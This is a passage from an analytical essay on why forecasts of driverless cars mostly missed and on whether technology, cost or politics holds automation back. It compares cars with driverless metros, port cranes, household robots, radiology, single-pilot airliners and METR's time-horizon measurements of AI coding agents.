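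| July 2017 | Chopra: full autonomy is at least a decade away | "Societal friction" | Date nearly certain to hold, reason doubtful |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis at scale in 2019 | – | Missed |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no major US city will have a driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Scientific | Wrong if remote assistance is allowed |
| January 2018 | Brooks: 50 of the 100 biggest US cities won't have driverless taxis before 2028 | Slow roll-out | Very likely right |
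| March 2019 | Urmson: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years | – | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Regulators, in some places | Missed; there were none |

### How the verdict depends on the wording

Google's forecast ran out in February 2018. Whether it came true depends on what counts as a driverless car.

| Definition | When a company first met it | Verdict |
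|---|---|---|
| A car on a public road with nobody at the wheel | Late 2017, near Phoenix | Just in time |
| A driverless taxi open to the public in one city | October 2020, Phoenix | Two years and eight months late |
| A car that drives anywhere a person can | Not yet | Almost nine years late and counting |

The first verdict has a factual basis. *The winding road to fully automated cars passes more milestones* (2017), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes a news report from that year that "there are now actual driverless cars on the roads in Phoenix". The reporter, Timothy B. Lee, had bet against such cars seven years earlier. But most readers of Google's claim would have expected much more than a pilot in one suburb. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally suggested a car a family could own, and only later came to mean a taxi service.

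Whether Brooks's own forecast for 2032 has come true also depends on wording. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, grants that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like what he described, eight years early. He doesn't count it, because remote workers help the cars and because a Waymo rarely drops him at his own door. He says that in 2018 people took "self-driving" to mean that no person would help the car. That fairly describes what many companies were promising, but he is mistaken that Level 4 rules out remote assistance.

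In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed this rule for a different forecast. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* counts services with remote help towards the 50 cities. The change makes little difference to that forecast, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 15 cities during 2027 to prove him wrong. If he applied the relaxed rule to the 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it as a failure.

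Brooks also worded most of his predictions as "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that year, so a cautious person can nearly always get it right by choosing a distant one. Predicting that something will happen by a given year is riskier. Brooks predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area to make way for driverless cars, and he now thinks this prediction is in "grave danger" of failing.

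### What the missed dates reveal

We can't identify the obstacle from a missed date alone. But if the law already allowed the service, the forecaster must have misjudged the technology or its cost.

General Motors missed its target date for driverless cars, although California and Arizona had both allowed them by April 2018, well before that date. Cruise, its driverless subsidiary, didn't apply for its last Californian permit until November 2021. Ford missed its date too, and in October 2022 it announced the closure of Argo AI, the company developing its driverless system. Ford said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, which is a judgement about technology and cost.

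Musk's forecast of 2015 is especially useful because he estimated the two delays separately. He expected Tesla to finish the technology by 2017 and regulators to take another year. Texas legalised driverless cars in September 2017, about a year ahead of his schedule, but Tesla didn't run taxis there without a monitor until January 2026, at least eight years after he expected the technology to be ready. In 2019 he said that Tesla would lack approval in some places in 2020 but would surely have it somewhere. He was right, but having approval didn't bring driverless Teslas any sooner.

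Urmson's 2019 forecasts were better than Brooks made them sound. Brooks took Urmson's "30 to 50 years" as an estimate of when Level 5 would arrive. A reader replied with fuller quotations showing that Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. The small deployments came on time, but the tens of thousands of vehicles he also predicted did not. Waymo's fleet, the largest in the United States, had only about 2,000 cars in August 2025.

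Lee won his bet on its terms, which required a service that anyone could buy and barred help from people in the car or "over the air". Washington's law was enough to make the trip impossible in 2026. But no driverless service linked the two cities either, and Waymo's cars depend on remote assistants, so Lee would have won even if Washington had legalised driverless taxis years ago.

Lee was less accurate about the order of events. He thought politicians wouldn't debate the subject seriously until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers, and would then delay for several years. That was a reasonable guess in 2010, since the law barely addressed such cars. *Notes on Autonomous Cars* quotes a 2012 newspaper report that most states neither prohibited nor permitted them. But California's governor signed a law on testing them that September, less than two years after the bet.

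That law required the DMV to write rules for self-driving cars before January 2015, but the rules for cars with no driver took effect more than three years late. The delay was political, but it probably kept few cars off the road. Even in Arizona, where nothing prevented it, Waymo began testing without a driver only in late 2017.

Lee also guessed that an authoritarian country, such as China or Singapore, would deploy the cars first, because he thought Western democracies were bad at taking this kind of risk. But the first public service opened in Arizona. His technical forecast was much better. He expected software to match human drivers sometime in the 2020s, and Waymo's crash record suggests that its software has done so on the streets it serves.

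In *Driving across the uncanny valley*, the economist John Quiggin (2020) blamed the failure of his own optimistic forecasts on a cause that was partly technological and partly political. He thought a few highly publicised deaths had slowed the industry down. The most damaging was in 2018, when a test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted. Public reaction to a death can delay a technology that is ready, but this car had a safety driver because its makers did not yet trust it to drive alone.

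Forecasts of cost have been no more accurate. The Fortune essay that called policy the last major hurdle estimated that driverless taxis would cost about 25 cents a mile, and it cited an industry expert who expected 15 cents. Waymo's average fare in the Bay Area is roughly $2 a mile, and even the direct cost in the earlier worked example is 93 cents. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. The essay was wrong to treat both the technology and the economics as nearly settled.

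### Forecasts that blamed politics

Tusk thought driverless cars needed a federal law, and he hoped the 2016 election might bring Senator Charles Schumer and Representative Paul Ryan together to write it. They never did, but Waymo has opened in about 15 cities without it.

Chopra will probably be right about the date but wrong about the reason. His decade ends in July 2027, and no car is likely to match a human driver everywhere by then. He acknowledged serious technical problems but expected that society's objections would "soon" be a bigger obstacle than the technology. If they had become one, companies in permissive states would by now have cars that could drive everywhere and be waiting for other states to let them in, but no company has such a car, even in a permissive state like Texas.

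One of Chopra's warnings has held up well. He wrote that "AVs can't vote; workers can," and concern about drivers' jobs has since helped stop legislation in New York and Washington.

The Christian Science Monitor expected two further delays once the technology was ready. Federal regulators would have to write standards before approving the cars, and insurers would resist until someone settled who was liable. But Waymo has opened in one city after another with neither matter settled. Carmakers seem to have shared the Monitor's general view. Reason's *Will Politicians Block Our Driverless Future?* reported that Ford, Toyota, Volvo, Tesla and Google expected "self-steering" cars to be widely available by 2020 and fully autonomous ones less than five years later. Its only reservation was that lawmakers and regulators might ruin everything.

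The best example of a forecast that failed because of the law alone is Waymo's much more recent plan to open in Washington in 2026. The city's law still requires a human driver. We can't be sure that Waymo's cars were ready, since they had never driven there with nobody at the wheel, but the company has a good record with such plans. It named Austin and Atlanta as its new cities for 2025 and opened in both. It then promised to reach ten cities in 2026 and passed that number by November.

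### Sceptics overtaken by events

Levy and Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task nobody could reduce to rules. They were partly right, because engineers made progress by training software on examples instead of writing every rule. But machines now do this part of driving unusually well. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers do.

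More recent sceptics claimed too early to have been proved right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise but not to Waymo, whose weekly rides then grew about tenfold in two years. In the same article, Brooks warned readers to prepare for another possible "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up. Waymo's $5 billion loan in October 2026 suggests that money is still available for driverless cars, at least.

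Brooks also misjudged Tesla. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that taxis without a steering wheel were "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never come. Tesla introduced such a taxi, the Cybercab, in Austin that September. Brooks had good reasons for doubt. In October 2025 Musk had promised 500 taxis in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he was promising only to double a fleet of about 30. Musk had also said Tesla would open in six more metropolitan areas in 2025, and it opened in none of them. Brooks was right to discount Musk's dates, but Musk's poor record as a forecaster was weak evidence about how fast Tesla's engineers were working. The Cybercab's safety is still unproven, so Brooks may yet be right that Tesla's service won't last.

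Brooks's larger mistake was about how driverless cars would arrive. In 2018 and 2019 he expected cities to adapt to them first, with reserved freeway lanes, marked pick-up points and areas closed to human drivers. Waymo instead put its cars on ordinary streets with other traffic. Some of his dates have held up even though the developments they referred to never happened.

Other doubters have changed their minds. In *I was wrong about self-driving*, a blogger recalls assuming that the technology would stop improving before it could handle rare cases, and would always be "5 years and one milestone away". Seeing Waymo's test cars in New York prompted the blogger to reconsider. Those cars had people at the wheel, so they were rather weak evidence, but Waymo's services elsewhere would have justified the same conclusion.

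### Which forecasts people remember

The fourteen forecasts in the table aren't a representative sample. People remember and repeat bold predictions more than cautious ones, so any list of famous forecasts will contain too many that failed. Brooks has a list of 20 predictions by executives, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled. But an executive who said in 2017 that the work would take a long time is unlikely to have made the list.

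*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader survey of published timelines that reached a similar result. The survey found that by September 2022 no earlier prediction about Levels 3 to 5 had come true, and that companies and investors were more optimistic than policymakers and researchers. Selection bias is less likely to explain the failed predictions here, although Waymo's taxis in Phoenix would already have met a modest forecast about Level 4.

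Companies have reasons to announce early dates whether or not they believe them. A launch date can sell cars, and it attracts investors and engineers who might otherwise go to a rival with a more exciting one. Brooks says many Tesla owners paid in advance for software because the company suggested their cars would soon earn money as taxis. The missed dates are therefore better evidence of what companies wanted others to believe than of what engineers believed. Sceptics have interests too. In his 2026 post, Brooks contrasts Waymo's use of remote workers with the warehouse robots his own company sells, which he says need no such workers.

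Collections of failed predictions rarely include Waymo's plans for new cities. Those plans covered only the next year and involved cars that already carried passengers elsewhere, so they were much easier to get right than a prediction of when something will be invented.

### Surveys and models

AI researchers who answer surveys usually aren't raising money for a product launch. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them in 2016 when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted them. The median answer for driving a truck was 2027. Because the question was about ability rather than adoption, legal delays shouldn't count against the forecast. With a year to go, 2027 looks too early for the job as a whole. Aurora's trucks drive themselves on some Texas routes, but in May 2026 the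 company was still working on driving in heavy rain and through the full range of roadworks.

A later edition of the survey shows how much such answers depend on wording. In 2023 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that most of the 69-year gap must come from their wording. Asking when a machine could "drive a truck" and when it could "replace a truck driver" might produce dates just as far apart.

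Duboz and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, take another approach. They use the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread, to draw slow, medium and fast paths for automated cars in Europe up to 2050. It assumes that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others copy earlier buyers:

new buyers this year = (p + q × share who have already bought) × people still to buy

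Here p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. Duboz and colleagues set p at 0.002, so 0.2% of the eventual buyers buy in the first year. With that p, half of those buyers have bought after about 17 years if q is 0.3, and after about 11 years if q is 0.5.

There are no sales figures for self-driving cars from which to estimate q, so Duboz and colleagues chose values that made the curves pass through adoption levels taken from earlier publications. They adjusted the curves after interviewing seven experts in 2023. We can use the model to calculate how fast adoption would have to grow to reach a given level by a given year, but not to predict when a car will be good enough to sell, because the launch date is an assumption. The equation also has no term for law, reliability or price, so we can't use it to choose between the three kinds of obstacle.

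Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, tries to calculate the date from the technology itself. Paul Perrone, who runs a robotics company, assumes that a car's failure rate falls steadily as it covers more test miles and its makers fix what goes wrong. The number of miles needed is:

miles needed = (a × s ÷ target rate)^(1/b)

For robotaxis, Perrone sets the starting failure rate (a) at 0.0001, the number of people killed in a fatal failure (s) at 2, and the measure of how quickly testing improves the car (b) at 0.4. He calculates that reaching a target of one fatal failure in 100 million miles would take 57 billion miles of testing. He subtracts a tenth because city taxis face slightly simpler conditions than private cars, and assumes a billion real or simulated miles a year, so testing would take about 51 years. He adds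 at least three years for production and approval, which puts broad use of robotaxis without routine remote help in the late 2070s.

This date depends almost entirely on b, which Perrone chose by judgement. His illustration of the method uses values between 0.3 and 0.5. The model can't support any particular date, because the same calculation gives about four months of testing when b is 0.5 and nearly 200,000 years when b is 0.3.

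Perrone also estimates that computers powerful enough for robotaxis are about 20 years away. He assumes that the computing a car needs doubles with each additional road user it has to consider, and that the computing available in cars doubles every two and a half years. Each extra pedestrian therefore adds two and a half years to the wait. Real planning software takes many shortcuts, which Perrone allows for by reducing the total computing by a fixed proportion, but this doesn't change the extra wait per pedestrian. The wait for computers doesn't change his date for robotaxis, because he assumes that 70% of the testing can be done before those computers are available, and that much testing takes about 36 years.

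### Forecasts still open

Waymo and Aurora will probably miss their fleet targets for the end of 2026. Waymo aimed to have 8,000 cars, but its recalls in November covered only 4,488. Aurora expected to have 200 driverless trucks and was still far short of that in October. Production delays are a large part of the reason, so a miss would show little about how well Aurora's trucks drive.

A better-known bet runs until 1 January 2030. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood wagers $10,000 for charity that passengers will not be able to use commercially available Level 5 cars in any of the ten most populous US cities by then. John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, bets that they will. The car must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and must require no human attention during the journey. Atwood thinks everyone underestimates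 how difficult this is.

The terms of the bet could be disputed. Manufacturers assign SAE levels themselves, so a company could call its car Level 5 and offer rides in Houston while the car still failed on some roads. It is also unclear whether a remote assistant's attention counts. Waymo's current service wouldn't win the bet for Carmack on any reading, because its cars work only in bounded areas. Atwood is the strong favourite, since at Karpathy's rate of roughly one nine every two years, the cars would gain only one or two more nines before the deadline.

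Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not serve every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, before 2035. He chose these neighborhoods because they are difficult to drive in, but both states also require a human operator. If those laws are still in force in 2034, his forecast will come true however well the cars can drive, and it may be impossible to tell from it whether the obstacle was scientific or political.

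## Tasks where only one kind of obstacle is present

People who blame politics for the slow spread of driverless cars often say it also slows the automation of most other work. Driving is a poor test of this broader claim because faults, laws and costs all hold the cars back at once. Other tasks are better for separating these obstacles. A metro train runs on a closed track, so a computer can drive it without facing most of the problems that make driverless cars fail, and a robot that tidies a bedroom needs no permit.

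### Driverless metros

The world's first fully automated metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981. Driverless lines then took 29 years to reach a combined 500 km and eight more to reach 1,000 km, according to Rail UK. In 2023 they totalled 1,686 km, only 9% of the world's metro length (Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*).

In 2018 UITP, the international association of public transport, expected the total to triple to about 3,000 km by 2022 if every confirmed project kept to its schedule. In 2023 the actual total was little more than half that. Forecasts can miss badly even when the technology is proven, so the missed dates for driverless cars are weaker evidence of a scientific obstacle than they seem.

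Railways grade automation from 1 to 4. At grade 2 the train drives and stops itself, while a driver in the cab starts it and deals with emergencies. At grade 4 it needs no staff aboard. RATP (2016), which runs the Paris metro, reported that 90% of its network was at grade 2, so on most of its lines a computer already drove the trains, with a paid driver in the cab.

Full automation is now the usual design for new metro lines, according to UITP. New lines have no drivers who might lose their jobs and no old equipment to replace, so they don't show whether unions or costs hold back the conversion of older lines. Converting an existing line requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and barriers or sensors to protect the track at every station. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports that an operator can recover the cost within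 a decade if it converts when the old equipment is due for replacement.

Suppose trains and signals last 35 years, so each line gets one cheap chance to convert to driverless operation in that time. If every operator took it, about 3% of older lines would convert each year, and about 40% would have converted since Paris finished converting its busy Line 1 in 2012. Only a handful of the world's older lines have done so, which means the replacement cycle can't be the whole reason conversion has been slow.

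Union opposition explains some of the remaining delay, though Paris has strong unions and RATP still converted Line 1, and then Line 4, without major disruption. In London, the government made work on driverless trains a condition of its pandemic bailouts despite fierce union opposition, but the transport authority itself concluded that conversion would cost billions and be poor value. Cost probably accounts for more of the delay than labour politics does, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The two also interact, because if a union can keep staff on the trains, the operator loses the savings that would have paid for the barriers.

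### Port cranes

The labour obstacle is easier to see at American ports, where it is written into a contract. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its contract runs until September 2030 and bars equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can add semi-automated cranes only on terms that protect union jobs. Rotterdam has had an automated terminal since 1993, so the machines exist.

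West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, whose contract has let employers automate since 2008. Yet only three of roughly a dozen container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated by the mid-2020s. Low returns may explain why. A 2018 McKinsey study found that automated terminals had operating costs 15% to 35% lower than ordinary ones, but were 7% to 15% less productive and earned a lower return on investment.

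If the eastern ban had ended in 2008 and the eastern ports had then behaved like California's, perhaps a quarter of their terminals would have automated by now. The contract prevents automation at that quarter, and cost prevents it at the rest. A quarter may be too low, because the western union also resisted automation, fighting the permit for one of the three Californian projects in 2019. Even at automated terminals, dockworkers still fasten containers to the ship by hand, so part of the job remains unsolved.

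### Household robots

Robots in private homes face ordinary product-safety rules but need no licence, and no union bargains over who loads a family's dishwasher. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* said in 2021 that robots had long cleaned floors in homes, but that none could properly clean a table full of objects.

Engineers have since made progress. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. Two-armed robots on wheels put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms. After training on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. It still had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were physically hard to open.

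Results were worse on longer chores. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest held in late 2025, teams trained software to do 50 household tasks in a detailed simulator. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Small errors add up quickly in long chores. A robot that handles each object correctly 98% of the time would clear 50 objects from a kitchen without a mistake in only 36% of attempts.

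In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000. When a Wall Street Journal columnist tried it, a person was controlling the robot remotely, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

The price can't be the main obstacle. A household that pays a cleaner $25 an hour for eight hours a week spends $10,400 a year, so a robot that did the job as well would pay for itself in about two years. Robots have probably improved during 2026, but in the 2025 results they fell well short of people at ordinary physical tasks that the law allowed them to do. That is hard to reconcile with the view that politics keeps machines from doing most human work.

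### Radiology

The OECD chapter distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. It suggests, for example, that software might one day be able to do most of physicians' tasks but never be allowed to, because of ethical objections or social pressure. Radiologists are the obvious test case, since much of their work is looking at digital images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

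American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. But in 2025, diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, according to an article by Deena Mousa in Works in Progress magazine.

One reason is scientific. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and scored it by how often it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without. It did this 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 82% of the time at a different hospital. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, so it may have learned which hospitals have more pneumonia cases instead of what pneumonia looks like. Newer systems are better, but a good benchmark score still doesn't guarantee the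 same performance in a hospital the software has never seen.

Other reasons are legal and financial. US law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Medicare generally pays for a doctor's reading but rarely pays separately for one by software, so a hospital that let software read alone would lose income. It would also have no doctor to share the blame for a missed tumour.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial there with more than 100,000 women, software sorted the images by risk and sent most of the low-risk ones to a single radiologist. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers. American practices normally use one reader already, so they could not save work this way unless the law let software read some mammograms alone. The Swedish trial did not test whether that would be safe, because at least one radiologist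 still read every image.

The law may well be the binding obstacle to automating the reading of mammograms that software can reliably identify as normal. It can't be the binding obstacle to automating a radiologist's whole job, because radiologists also perform procedures, choose scans and advise other doctors. Cheaper reading may even lead doctors to order more scans.

### Airliners with one pilot

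Autopilot can fly an airliner for most of a journey, but the rules require two pilots. Aircraft makers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Pilots' unions campaigned against the idea, and the two-pilot rule could easily have looked like purely a matter of labour politics.

The agency's 2025 study found technical reasons for the rule. It concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could show that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. The pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, or make a mistake that a colleague would have caught. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, and resting pilots woken by an emergency would need time before they could think clearly.

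The missing technology is an obstacle here under the test for regulators' orders, because the agency is open to cockpits that monitor the pilot and take over more of the work. Unions might still resist such a cockpit after engineers had built it, so politics could turn out to be a second obstacle. But lifting the rule now would remove a safeguard that no machine has yet proved able to replace adequately.

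### Software and the 80% problem

A company can let an AI system write its code without asking any regulator, and researchers have measured AI most carefully on software work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to predict how often a system succeeds at tasks of each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the system's predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can run alone.

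In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was only just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, although the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same chart as showing four. To raise its success rate from 50% to 80%, the system needs tasks about a fifth as long. The shape of METR's curve lets us work out roughly what higher standards would require:

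chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

Horizons of 16 hours and three hours make k about 0.83, which gives these figures.

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and could be far off. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which the simple curve doesn't reflect. But the general pattern is the one Karpathy described for cars, where each extra nine of reliability is very hard to gain.

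Some of the failures are consistent rather than random. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. Waymo's cars may also fail consistently, since several of them drove into closed lanes on the same day.

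Both horizons have grown fast. In August 2025, GPT-5 had horizons of two hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Mythos Preview's figures are about seven times as high, but METR changed its set of tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% (METR, 2026). If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by as much, both horizons grew roughly four- or fivefold in nine months. A fixed limit on reliability should have slowed the growth of the 80% horizon, but there is no sign of that.

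Forecasters have tended to underestimate this progress, whereas most predicted dates for driverless cars were too early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that an Anthropic model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. The plausible range for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks left.

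This is why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in May. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

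Some of the new tasks required judgment. METR asked models to design tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

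Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

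Naam calculates from these data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is partly his own estimate, because he allowed for impossible or ambiguous requests. METR's figure of three hours is longer partly because of how METR measures. It times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. METR also chose tasks that a computer could mark, while real work is often vaguer. Naam concludes that progress at OpenAI between June and October was much slower than popular forecasts implied. But success rates doubled in seven months, which doesn't suggest a ceiling.

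Nothing in the law stopped OpenAI's agents from finishing the other half of those tasks. They failed because they were not yet good enough.

### What carries over to driving

Metros and ports show that people can keep a job for decades after machines can do it, so building a competent AI driver would not by itself put driverless cars on every street. Driverless taxis have an advantage over both, though, because they use existing roads and a new operator like Waymo employs no taxi drivers who could strike. Opponents have to persuade a legislature instead, as they did in Washington.

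Programming suggests that a task can remain unsolved even when no law prevents machines from doing it, and that better models can still make quick progress on it. This is reason to doubt both the claim that politics is the only obstacle left and the claim that machines will never be reliable enough to drive. But we can't infer from it how fast cars will improve. When METR compared several fields in 2025, it estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software was doubling about once every 20 months, much more slowly than horizons for programming.

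One reason to expect slower progress in driving than in programming is that a programmer can benefit from a system that often fails. If an agent attempts a three-hour task, succeeds 46% of the time, and always needs 15 minutes of checking, it saves an average of about 68 minutes per task. The real saving is smaller because work that looks finished can need substantial correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. But a person supervising a car must watch for the whole trip, so a taxi company saves none of the driver's wages until the car can drive unsupervised.

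Cars also have to perceive the world through sensors that glare and snow can blind, while a coding agent receives its files as exact text. In this respect driving is more like housework than coding. But roads have lanes, signs and rules that kitchens lack, and a household robot has to grip objects, which a car mostly has to avoid. The weak results of household robots are therefore only loose evidence about how well cars can drive themselves.

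The largest difference is what happens after a mistake. A programmer can run an agent's code in isolation, reject it if a test fails, and restore the old version if a fault appears later. A household robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. A car at 65 mph can't try again, and the closest it can come to undoing a mistake is to stop, which may be dangerous in a freeway lane.
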